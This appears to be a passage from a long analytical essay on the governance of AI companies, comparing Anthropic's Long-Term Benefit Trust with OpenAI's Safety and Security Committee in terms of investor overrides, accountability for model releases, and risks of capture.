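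Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Wegovy and Ozempic, is an example of appointment power used successfully. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a philanthropic body, controls the company through an investment firm, Novo Holdings. At the end of 2025, Novo Holdings held 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes, according to its *Annual Results 2025*. Its share of the votes is larger because its A shares carry ten votes each and ordinary B shares carry one, as Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group* explains.

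By the autumn of 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. Its share price had slumped, and it had already replaced its chief executive. The board wanted to add a few new members and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a much larger overhaul. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced on October 21 that the two had failed to agree and that seven of the twelve board members would leave, including the chair, Helge Lund. Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen reported that the foundation had pushed them out for reacting too slowly to the company's decline in the US market.

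The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said it did not want to wait for the annual meeting in March. At a special meeting on November 14, stockholders elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to also chair the company, along with three other new directors. Some investors protested (BNN Bloomberg, *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair*, 2025) but didn't have the votes to stop the election. Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, plans to stay for two or three years. In BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma’s board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*, he says the foundation does not want to be this involved in the long term.

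The outgoing directors cited the foundation's majority and agreed not to stand again, so the foundation did not have to vote them out. The foundation had also backed the new chief executive and his plans, which gave managers little reason to revolt. At OpenAI, by contrast, the directors had removed the person most of the staff wanted to keep.

Novo's foundation also owns economic stock, so it loses money along with other investors when the company does badly. Novo Holdings' assets fell by 34% in 2025, largely because of Novo Nordisk's share price, according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd*. Anthropic's Trust has no such stake, which frees the trustees to oppose a profitable launch, but other stockholders can't assume that the trustees share their losses. The Trust also elects only four of seven directors, so it would find it harder to change the company's course.

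The dispute at Novo Nordisk was about how to restore growth, so it is weak evidence about conflicts between profit and public safety. Fried and Reiter put the company in a different category because its foundation mostly needs dividends to pay for medical research and other good works, so its interests are much like those of other investors. They expect conflicts there to be relatively minor, although the one in 2025 was serious enough that most of the board was removed.

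### Fried and Reiter's argument

Mission guardians can do too much as well as too little, Fried and Reiter argue from the cases of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Their argument has six steps:

1. Some companies want to benefit society and don't trust directors chosen by investors to do it, so they give guardians power to override investors.
2. Benefiting society is an open-ended goal, and a company can't design incentives that reward guardians for achieving it.
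3. Guardians choose their own successors and investors can't replace them, so they answer to nobody.
4. Such guardians may give in to investors, partners and employees who own stock, which is the usual criticism. But they may also cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", in which they put investors at risk and defeat the mission as they themselves understand it.
5. This happened at both companies where investors had no legal way to remove the guardians.
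6. An investor override, which they call a "kill switch", makes it less likely. At Anthropic, as they describe the rules in May 2026, a large enough majority of stockholders could end the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Fear of this should make the Trust and its directors more moderate.

In an interview with Gioino, Fried predicted that if investors really disliked the guardians' plans, "the guardians will back off". Fried and Reiter don't expect the override to prevent justified objections. They think a large majority of stockholders is unlikely to strongly oppose the guardians when humanity is actually at risk, and that fear of public criticism or government intervention might restrain those who do.

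Fried and Reiter give other reasons to expect less trouble at Anthropic. The Trust's purposes include the stockholders' interests, whereas the OpenAI Foundation must put its mission first. The Trust also fills only part of the board and has no general veto. In a summary of their paper, they predict that any company that installs guardians in future will copy Anthropic and include an override.

This makes Anthropic the better model for investors, but not necessarily a safer one for the public. Fried and Reiter accept that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's more protected guardians are good for society. Their case for the override is strongest where companies would otherwise refuse to have guardians, since investors may accept a removable trust more readily than a permanent one.

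The paper discloses that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes it covers.

### Two failures in 26 years

Only two of the three companies had an open crisis. Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI had combined outside investors with a controlling nonprofit board for nearly five years before its own. That makes two crises in about 26 company-years, or roughly 7.7% a year. With so little data, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to more than 20%.

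Anthropic's clean record adds little evidence that its structure works. At a crisis rate of 7.7% a year, a company with no investor override would have about a 79% chance of avoiding a crisis in its first three years. Fried told Gioino that others might copy Anthropic if its structure works for 10 or 15 years. But at the same rate, a company without an override would have a 45% chance of avoiding a crisis for 10 years and a 30% chance of avoiding one for 15.

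The Trust has also had little opportunity to overuse its power, since its directors held a board majority for only 38 days. Fried and Reiter name Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as one of the Trust's four directors in April 2026, while loops lists Chris Liddell instead. If Fried and Reiter are right, a senior manager held one of the Trust's votes, which would have made a revolt against management even less likely. They say they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis, and list the company's youth and the people in charge among the possible reasons.

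The number of cases also depends on how one defines them. Fried and Reiter leave out Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla because these companies have mission-driven owners but no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk because their controllers also want profits. These exclusions make sense for studying how guardians and investors fight, but they leave too few cases to show whether the fights come from the legal structure or from the people involved.

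### What the fall in Unilever's share price can show

Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value shortly after the July 2021 announcement, but they also note that the company published disappointing results around the same time. Business Insider, their source for the fall, linked it to rising commodity prices that had reduced Unilever's expected profit margin. It is impossible to tell from the total how much of the loss was due to the announcement.

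Gioino puts the loss higher, at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. A longer period includes more of a slow boycott's effect, but also more unrelated news. By January 2022 investors were reacting to Unilever's failed attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drugmaker GSK. Other events also weaken the claim that the dispute forced out Unilever's chief executive. He announced his retirement in September 2022, after the failed bid and after the activist investor Nelson Peltz had joined the board.

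The state divestments are easier to trace to the decision, because officials cited it as their reason. Gioino puts them at almost $1 billion. Unilever was worth about $150 billion at the time, so the states sold less than 0.7% of the company. Sales of that size would probably not have lowered the share price much for long, though the publicity may have done more damage.

A better estimate would compare Unilever's share price with those of similar companies in the days between the license announcement and the financial results, though it would still miss the effects of any later boycott. The directors clearly did Unilever some harm, including lawsuits and years of lost management time, but the billions are an upper estimate of that harm.

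OpenAI's investors faced a real danger but did not suffer a comparable loss. The company might have been worth very little if most of the staff had left, but they stayed and the business kept growing. The episode supports the claim that unchecked guardians are risky for investors.

### Whether the guardians defeated their own missions

We can show that guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted only if we know what would have happened otherwise. The comparison is fairly clear at Ben & Jerry's. Zinger had a license that the company could have let expire, but he ended up with permanent rights. However, he did not get the English trademarks, and the directors won money for causes they supported. They may also have cared as much about taking a public stand as about stopping sales, a possibility Fried and Reiter raise in a footnote.

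The effect of the OpenAI directors' failure on safety is harder to judge. Altman stayed and several cautious people left, including Sutskever and Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may have become less safe. But Sutskever and Murati had both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so they did not leave simply because the board lost, and they might have left anyway. The following year, OpenAI's nonprofit also gained a committee with power over releases, which counts as a safety benefit of the crisis even if the crisis was not the only cause.

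*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that Ben & Jerry's structure left its mission exposed to a parent company that had different motives and too few limits on its power. The remedy would be stronger legal duties for the parent, whereas Fried and Reiter would give investors an easier way to remove the guardians.

Both views fit the events. The directors could start a dispute that Unilever didn't want, and Unilever could end it by transferring the business. The main disagreement is over whether the directors were entitled to start it. Fried and Reiter think they weren't, because the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability and philanthropy, and its articles described that mission as "nonpartisan". The directors said that selling in the West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity, which they were also responsible for protecting.

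### The quiet years

Counting crises leaves out what the guardians achieved without one. In 2008 Ben & Jerry's chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The independent directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever agreed to keep the factory open. This is the directors' account, which became public through a complaint they filed in court 14 years later. Outsiders might not have heard of it if the two sides had never fallen out.

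There may have been other cases like it, including plans that managers dropped because they expected an objection. A fair assessment would weigh two decades of such influence against the damage after 2021, but nobody has the records to do that. The quiet could also mean that the directors rarely asked for anything Unilever minded. Fried and Reiter also report that tensions were frequent and that the directors considered suing.

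An investor override is just as hard to judge when nobody uses it. Trustees who fear removal may drop a foolish objection, as Fried and Reiter hope, or a justified one, which would let a dangerous launch proceed. In both cases the public sees a launch go ahead without a dispute.

The guardians at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's were also less free from outside pressure than their legal rights suggested. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft reversed the board's decision in five days without a formal override. Magnum removed Ben & Jerry's independent directors by changing the bylaws, though the courts may still find that it had no right to. Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's present guardians to be cautious for now, partly because engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. A written override is more orderly than a mass resignation and lets investors act even when the staff side with the guardians,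 but it adds to pressures that may already be strong.

### When the threat of removal stops a good objection

The argument for an override depends on investors being able to tell a reasonable objection from an unreasonable one. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the trustees value stopping a risky launch at 30 and the Trust's future influence at 100. If they object, stockholders end the Trust with probability *p*, and the launch goes ahead anyway. The expected value of objecting is

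30(1 − *p*) − 100*p*

This is positive only if *p* is below about 23%. If stockholders recognize the objection as reasonable and *p* is 10%, the trustees object. For an unreasonable objection, worth only 5 to the trustees, *p* might be 50%, and they would not object. The override then works as Fried and Reiter expect.

If stockholders can't tell the good objection from the unreasonable one, *p* might be 30% for each, and the trustees would then drop both.

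If a launch were certain to cause a catastrophe, stopping it would be worth far more than 30 to the trustees, so they would object even if they were likely to lose their powers. The override is more likely to deter them when the evidence is uncertain. For example, 30 could be the value of avoiding a 5% chance of harm that the trustees rate at 600. Most such launches would be harmless, and stockholders would see a profitable product held back over a danger that never appeared. In the earlier example of a borderline biological test ten days before launch, the trustees could not yet have shown investors that their worry was justified.

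## Accountability: who answers for a release, and to whom

Investors can use an override to punish trustees who block too many releases. Accountability also has to cover failures to stop a dangerous model. Suppose that a month after a launch, criminals use the new model to shut down a hospital network. Accountability then depends on whether outsiders can trace the release to a particular person or body, whether those responsible have to explain it, and whether anyone can penalize them.

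Accountability is clearest for managers. Each company's release policy names the officials who sign off on a release, and the board can question them and dismiss the chief executive. But an investor could easily miss who these officials are at Anthropic. Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, didn't recall any explicit requirement to defer to the board. Investors have to read the Responsible Scaling Policy to learn that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

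It is harder to say how the Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would answer for the same launch.

### Tracing a launch back to the trustees

The trustees mainly decide appointments, and outsiders can't always trace even those to them. Anthropic didn't say who had chosen Chris Liddell, and outside writers disagreed about who held the Trust's four seats. Responsibility for an empty seat is clearer, because filling it is the trustees' job. But one of the four seats also needs another approval, so others may share the blame if that one stays empty.

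The trustees chose the directors, the directors kept the chief executive, and the chief executive approved the launch. Each step makes a bad launch weaker evidence about the trustees.

The earlier example of a careful and a careless director shows by how much. The careful one lets a bad launch through with probability 0.4 and the careless one with probability 0.7. Suppose now that good trustees pick a careful director 80% of the time and poor trustees only 50% of the time. If one director decides, the chance that a bad launch gets through is

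good trustees: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46

poor trustees: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55

An observer who starts out 50% confident that the trustees are good should lower that to about 46% after a bad launch. If a veto-holder with the same error rates as the directors had approved the launch, the observer's confidence in the veto-holder would fall from 50% to 36%. Confidence in the trustees would fall that far only after about three bad launches, each under a different director.

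Trustees can fairly say that one bad launch proves little about them, because they had no vote on it and could not tell directors how to vote. They are better judged on whom they appointed, how long they left a seat empty, and whether they replaced directors who kept making poor decisions. The public may wait years for enough evidence to make that judgment.

### Who can take the trustees to court

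The Trust is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who can sue. Its purpose is supposed to benefit humanity, but a member of the public can't sue the trustees for neglecting it. The hospital in the example might be able to sue Anthropic for damages, but that claim would not require the trustees to explain anything.

Delaware law lets a purpose trust name its own enforcers. In 2023, the lawyers who designed the Trust wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company could enforce it, and so could groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share of the company for long enough.

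Neither Anthropic's directors nor its managers are well placed to act for the public against the trustees. A company's board normally decides whether the company sues, but the trustees elect most of Anthropic's board, so the directors would have to sue the people who can remove them. Managers who wanted a launch have no reason to complain that the trustees were too lenient about it.

Stockholders are more independent of the trustees, but they profit from successful launches, so they would more often complain that the trustees were too strict. They could cite the designers' account, under which trustees must combine the pursuit of profit with the mission and with the interests of people the company affects. Stockholders might sue over a lax trustee if a disaster had ruined the share price, but they have much less reason to sue when the harm falls mainly on other people. If the 2023 terms still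 apply, investors who bought shares in November 2026 probably haven't held them long enough to sue.

The trustees also answer to each other. They serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, lists four trustees in late October: Neil Shah, who chairs the Trust, Ben Bernanke, Richard Fontaine and Christopher Stubbs. These four will choose the fifth. Annual terms make it easy to drop a trustee who has done badly, but four people who work together may be reluctant to do it. Frazier called the reliance on so few people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

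Managers have a stronger duty to explain themselves to the trustees than the trustees have to explain themselves to anyone else. Under the 2023 arrangement, trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. After a bad launch, trustees could use this right to find out what managers had known. The designers' account describes no requirement for the trustees to publish what they learn.

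### The trust agreement becomes public

For three years outsiders had only summaries of these rules. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique first posted on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently overrule or change the Trust, but the details were unclear.

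On October 7, 2026, loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, and guessed that the stock offering might make them public. On October 26 Anthropic filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits. The list of exhibits in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) includes the trust agreement, which therefore became public more than three weeks before the shares began trading. The list also includes a stockholders' agreement but doesn't mention a voting agreement. Voting agreements often end when a private company goes public, so this one may have lapsed.

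The filing gives Anthropic a legal reason to describe the Trust accurately, because US securities law lets investors sue over materially false statements in a registration statement. The law protects investors who lose money on the shares, but not people harmed by a model.

Outsiders can now check the rules but can't see how the trustees use them. As loops noted, the Trust itself didn't have to make any public filings. If the trustees spent a week trying to persuade directors to stop a launch and failed, the public might never find out.

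### Anthropic's Public Benefit Report

Anthropic explained in 2023 that public benefit status lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them answer to the public. It gave this lack of accountability as a reason for creating the Trust.

Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring progress. The law doesn't require the company to publish this report or have an outsider check it.

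Anthropic has chosen to do more than that by publishing a report for everyone and promising one each year. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith, and that it owes the public "an honest accounting of our work".

The chapters follow five goals, which Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page also lists: solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safe practice universal, strengthening democracy, expanding prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits. This structure is better suited to reviewing the company's whole effect on the world than to explaining why managers released a particular model, what the tests had found, and who had doubts.

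Anthropic also evaluates its own benefit to society, and experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, said it has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. Holding back a profitable model for safety would be such a case, and Anthropic could describe it in an annual report without revealing much that rivals could use.

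The Trust's closing commentary, of no more than two pages, appears in a company publication, after the company's assessment of itself and before the appendix. In April, when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, Shah said the Trust's role was to appoint directors who would balance the company's commitment to stockholders with its mission. By that definition, the trustees answer for the directors and only indirectly for what the company releases. Mowshowitz reaches a similar view from the registration statement, which he thinks makes the Trust look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

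If the trustees answer for directors, they could still account for specific decisions in a yearly commentary. They could explain why they chose each new director and why a seat was empty, and list any Risk Reports that needed their approval, with the decision on each. Two pages would be enough for this but not for an explanation of every launch, since a company that launched ten models a year would have a fifth of a page for each.

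### The Committee's confidential decisions

OpenAI's Committee reviews specific models, so its role in a launch should be easy to record. It can approve the model, require changes or halt the release, and each member's vote can go into the minutes.

That record is more complete if a launch needs the Committee's consent, because every launch then has a recorded "yes". If the Committee can only object, a launch may leave no record of its views, and nobody can tell later whether the members were satisfied, divided or too busy to review it. The public agreements don't settle which rule applies.

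In either case the public doesn't see the minutes. OpenAI published the Committee's recommendations on safety practices in September 2024, but there is no public list of the Committee's decisions on models. The two formal delays came out only in Zico Kolter's court testimony, and outsiders still don't know which models he meant. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because the law requires so little disclosure. As a US charity, the OpenAI Foundation must file an annual public tax return with details of its directors, their pay and its grants, but the return doesn't have to cover AI models.

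Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because the evidence might show an attacker how to get dangerous help from a model, and members may speak more frankly in private. But neither reason applies to a short notice giving the model's name, the date of the decision, and whether the Committee required changes. If OpenAI worried about rivals, it could publish the notice three months after the launch.

### What the attorneys general can do

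State attorneys general supervise the OpenAI Foundation because it is a charity, but this kind of supervision doesn't cover Anthropic's Trust, which is a noncharitable purpose trust. Members of the public generally can't sue a charity for straying from its purpose, so US states give that job to their attorneys general. The Foundation is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and both states supervise it. California's attorney general can investigate a charity, demand its records and take its directors to court if they misuse its assets or neglect their duties, and Delaware's has similar authority.

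The agreements of October 2025 make an attorney general's job easier because they turn general duties into specific promises. If OpenAI's managers launched a model that the Committee had halted, or if OpenAI abolished the Committee, an attorney general could point to a broken commitment. Aprill thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

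A bad decision made in good faith would be much harder to challenge. If the Committee studied the evidence, approved the model and turned out to be wrong, a court would ask whether the members had been careful and loyal to the mission. It would probably not penalize them for misjudging a difficult test. Attorneys general also employ lawyers rather than people who evaluate AI models, so they would need outside experts before they could question the Committee's judgment.

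Their influence was probably greatest before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed them not to object. Now they would have to investigate or sue a very rich company on their own initiative, while handling their offices' other work. But both are elected, and a disaster that voters blamed on OpenAI would give them a strong reason to act. For smaller failures, the Committee's members answer mainly to the Foundation's board, which can presumably replace them.

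### Two releases traced

The public record of OpenAI's Astra launch in September 2026 has a fairly full account of why the company delayed it, but much less about who decided to release it. OpenAI's framework assigns that decision to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, so one of them presumably approved the release.

The Committee's members very likely heard about Astra in a briefing, but outsiders can't tell whether they voted, asked for changes or let the managers' plan stand. When OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the public got a reason from a named person, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. Under the framework, though, Jain would have made the decision only as Altman's designee.

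In June 2026 Anthropic had to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline just after releasing them. If the release policy then assigned decisions as it does now, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved the launch. The Trust would have had a vote only on a Risk Report that relied on marginal risk. Otherwise, its influence would have come through the directors it had elected, who then held three of the seven board seats.

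Responsibility for the withdrawal is clearer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic announced it on Friday, June 12, because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using the models. The public knew within days which part of the government had acted. Companies can challenge such orders in court, and voters can punish the administration that issues them, so in this respect it was easier to hold someone accountable for the government's decision than for either company's launch.

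But it was not a considered safety decision of the kind Amodei had asked for earlier that month. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), he wanted mandatory testing and audits, and he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a deployment when outside assessments found unacceptable risks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, warned in the same article that evaluators would be under pressure to finish quickly if checks were tied to a launch. She preferred regular assessments, perhaps every quarter, of the most capable models inside each company. These would also help with accountability by producing dated evidence of what a company knew, whether or not it was about to launch anything.

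### Whether a veto clarifies blame or moves it

Supporters of a veto can argue that it makes clear who is responsible when a launch causes harm. The chief executive chose to release the model, and the Committee, whose consent was required, allowed it. Its members can't say that they had no vote on the release, as Anthropic's trustees could.

The danger is that managers will use the Committee's approval as an excuse, and take less care because they expect to have one. Suppose an extra round of tests would cost a company $3 million and lower the chance of a serious accident from 4% to 2%. An accident would cost the company $200 million in damages and lost business. The tests are then worth

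0.02 × $200 million = $4 million

and the managers run them. Now suppose that the Committee's approval would persuade courts and customers that the company had been careful, so an accident would cost it only $100 million. The tests are worth $2 million, and the managers skip them. The risk is back at 4% unless the Committee finds the problem itself. It has to stop more than half of the accidents that would otherwise happen, or the public is worse off than if there had been no veto.

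With these numbers, the managers keep testing if approval shields them from at most a quarter of the cost. If they keep testing and the Committee stops half of the remaining accidents, the risk falls to 1%. So a veto and careful managers work well together, but only if approval doesn't excuse the managers.

The Committee can prevent some of this by refusing to consider a model until the tests are done. Kolter testified that it often asked for more data, which suggests that it already works this way. The company could also make the chief executive sign a statement that the evidence is complete, with dismissal as the penalty for a false one. US law similarly requires the chief executives of public companies to personally certify financial reports.

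OpenAI's directors, too, can use the Committee to avoid responsibility. They can still stop a launch but may leave the hard cases to the specialists. Anthropic's directors can't do this with an ordinary launch, because the Trust has no vote on it. This is an advantage of appointment power, since the chief executive's fellow directors are publicly known and responsible for overruling him if they think he is wrong.

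The advantage is smaller if the directors never vote. At Anthropic a launch can go ahead without a board decision, so the trustees can't tell afterwards which directors had private doubts and which never read the evidence, and they have little to go on when they decide whom to keep. A recorded board vote on each major launch would fix this without giving the Trust any new power over releases.

Anthropic's exception for marginal risk requires the Trust's approval, which gives managers who want to decide alone a reason to avoid using it. But if they expect trouble, they may prefer to use it so that the trustees share the blame.

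A veto seems better than the power to choose directors for holding someone accountable for a particular release. Managers can misuse an approval, though certification and a demanding committee can limit that, but trustees can't be held accountable for a release they had no vote on. OpenAI's veto has so far given the public little of this accountability, because the people who could hold the Committee responsible don't know what it decided.

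## Capture: who can influence, replace or overrule the controlling body

Secrecy also makes capture hard to detect. A controlling body is captured when it serves the people it should be checking, or some other outside interest. A captured committee can hold every meeting, read every report and still approve whatever the managers want.

Several groups have a reason to influence, replace or overrule the controlling body. Managers choose what information the body sees and can offer its members jobs. Founders may hold enough votes to change the rules. Investors and suppliers control money and computing power, and governments can award contracts or issue orders. Members' friends and colleagues can capture them without meaning to, by making some opinions awkward to hold. At Anthropic the first two groups overlap, because Dario and Daniela Amodei both run the company and belong to the group of founders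 that controls the general stockholder vote.

### The trustees since 2023

At least nine people have served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in a little over three years. Only its chair, Neil Shah, remains from the original five.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Shah | Global health | 2023 | Still serving |
| Kanika Bahl | Global health | 2023 | By October 2026 |
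| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism charities | 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Policy research, at the RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | Mid-2026 | Still serving |
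| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysics | October 2026 | Still serving |

Three of the five trustees who left did so within eight months of being announced. Anthropic gave ordinary reasons for the first two departures. Matheny wanted to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano took a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. But frequent departures help managers even when each one has a good explanation, because the founders know the company thoroughly while most of the trustees are still learning how it works, mainly from the people they oversee.

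Zinner reports that trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit and need only a majority vote to choose a new trustee. They must first notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, so a senior manager hears about a candidate before the appointment. The committee has only a right to be notified, but trustees who depend on managers for briefings would find it awkward to ignore a strong objection.

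Someone who wanted to control a full Trust would have to win over three of its five members. Because terms last one year, those three could decline to renew the other two and choose friendly replacements, filling all five seats with allies within a year. Investors and governments can't install a trustee of their own because the members choose the trustees themselves.

The trustees have no stake in the company, but a fee for their work could influence them. If managers could raise or cut the fee each year, they could use it to pressure the trustees. Fixing the fee in advance in the trust agreement would prevent this.

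### A trustee who became an executive

Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Cuéllar was joining the Trust. He was a former justice of the Supreme Court of California and, at the time, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In August he left the Trust for an executive job at Anthropic.

Anthropic has an obvious use for a former judge who understands its governance, so the move doesn't show that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. The example it sets matters more. If a trustee thinks there is a 10% chance of an Anthropic job that would pay $5 million more than the alternatives, an expected $500,000 depends on good relations with the managers. Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested" in its registration statement, but a possible job is a financial interest too.

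A rule could bar trustees from working for the company for, say, two years after they leave. But this would make recruitment harder, because someone who served a one-year term would then be unable to work there for two more years. A trustee near the end of a career might not mind. Bernanke, for example, is in his seventies and probably has little to gain from a job at Anthropic.

### Fewer AI safety specialists

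None of the four trustees in office in late October came from AI safety research. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

The Trust never had many specialists, so the change is smaller than it may look. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among the first five trustees, and he left in April 2024. The trustees have since had several chances to replace him with someone similar, but they chose people with other strengths.

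Anthropic's reasons for these choices concern judgment and public experience. When the Trust appointed Bernanke, Anthropic emphasized that he had led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. That experience is relevant because a central banker in a crisis has to make expensive decisions on incomplete evidence while powerful companies lobby for different ones. The company still lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise.

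Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance and expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so its lack of specialists could matter more later. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a critic who calls the Trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The critic also complains that at least one director the Trust elected has no visible focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. That is weak evidence about how the director would vote on a launch, since people can take a danger seriously without having written about it.

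The shift probably lowers the risk of capture through social ties and raises the risk of capture through reliance on managers for information. Several early trustees and some of the people who built Anthropic had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of helping others. Trustees from the same circle as the founders may trust them too readily. Bernanke and Stubbs made their names elsewhere and have less to lose socially by disagreeing with the founders. But they are also less able to spot a missing test in a safety report, so they have to rely more on the managers' account. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they have less real authority than a specialist with the same formal authority.

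The trustees could reduce this problem by giving their empty fifth seat to an AI safety researcher. But the field is small, and most candidates have worked for one of the leading companies or know people who do. Christiano now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

### Pressure from investors and governments

Investors have very little voting power over Anthropic. Zinner reports from the final prospectus that Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but their shares are Class N, which carries no vote on general matters. (OpenAI has an unrelated Class N stock, which the OpenAI Foundation uses to elect directors.) Public investors can vote, but Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that they generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

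Suppliers could instead gain influence through their contracts. Anthropic can still draw $10 billion of financing from Google if it meets certain conditions, and up to $2.5 billion from the chipmaker AMD as it receives and deploys AMD's chips. Broadcom supplies computing equipment and has offered to lend Anthropic money toward the cost. Zinner points out that having these rights isn't evidence that any supplier has used them as leverage. A supplier that did could press for or against a launch. Chip sellers gain when Anthropic launches more models, but Google also sells a rival model and might not mind a delay.

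This kind of pressure would reach the managers first, then the directors, and the trustees last. Microsoft used a similar route in November 2023, when its job offers to OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's decision.

A government can put more pressure on a company than any investor can. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* described Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as unresolved. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that on August 27 a federal court in California ruled that the government had retaliated unlawfully by designating the company a supply-chain risk. A less wealthy company might have given in before the ruling.

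Trustees or directors would be under a kind of capture if they approved an unsafe model for fear of losing government contracts, or held back a safe one to please an official. A company that obeys a lawful order is not captured. Both companies have chosen overseers with government experience. Fontaine once advised Senator John McCain, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, sits on OpenAI's Committee. Such people can tell a serious threat from an empty one, but they may also sympathize more with their former colleagues than an outsider would. There is no public evidence that this has affected a launch at either company.

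### The old override

An override is a procedure that lets others overrule the controlling body, or change or end its powers. Anthropic planned one for its Trust from the start. In 2023 it called the Trust an experiment and described "failsafe" provisions that let large supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the Trust gained more board seats.

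The AI policy writer Zach Stein-Perlman focused on these provisions in his 2024 critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, because Anthropic had not published the size of the majorities. He also suspected a loophole in the right of long-standing stockholders to enforce the agreement. In a follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that an independent person had told him this was normal under Delaware law and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. He welcomed the answer but had not checked it, and he remained somewhat suspicious.

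Two years later, loops found no override in the September 2026 charter and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. That fits both Anthropic's description in 2023 and Fried and Reiter's account of the rules in May 2026.

### Founders, employees and the new override

The stock offering gave the co-founders' Class F share 50.1% of the general vote, which selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute. A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote the share, so any four of them control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

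Anthropic justifies this by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan. The company also warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price. It cites as evidence of restraint that it has not developed image or video generation models, although they would sell.

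The founders' votes far exceed their financial stake. Dario Amodei reportedly owns about 2% of the company (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, 2026), and all seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. They can therefore refuse investors who want a faster launch and anyone who wants a slower one, except the directors the Trust elects.

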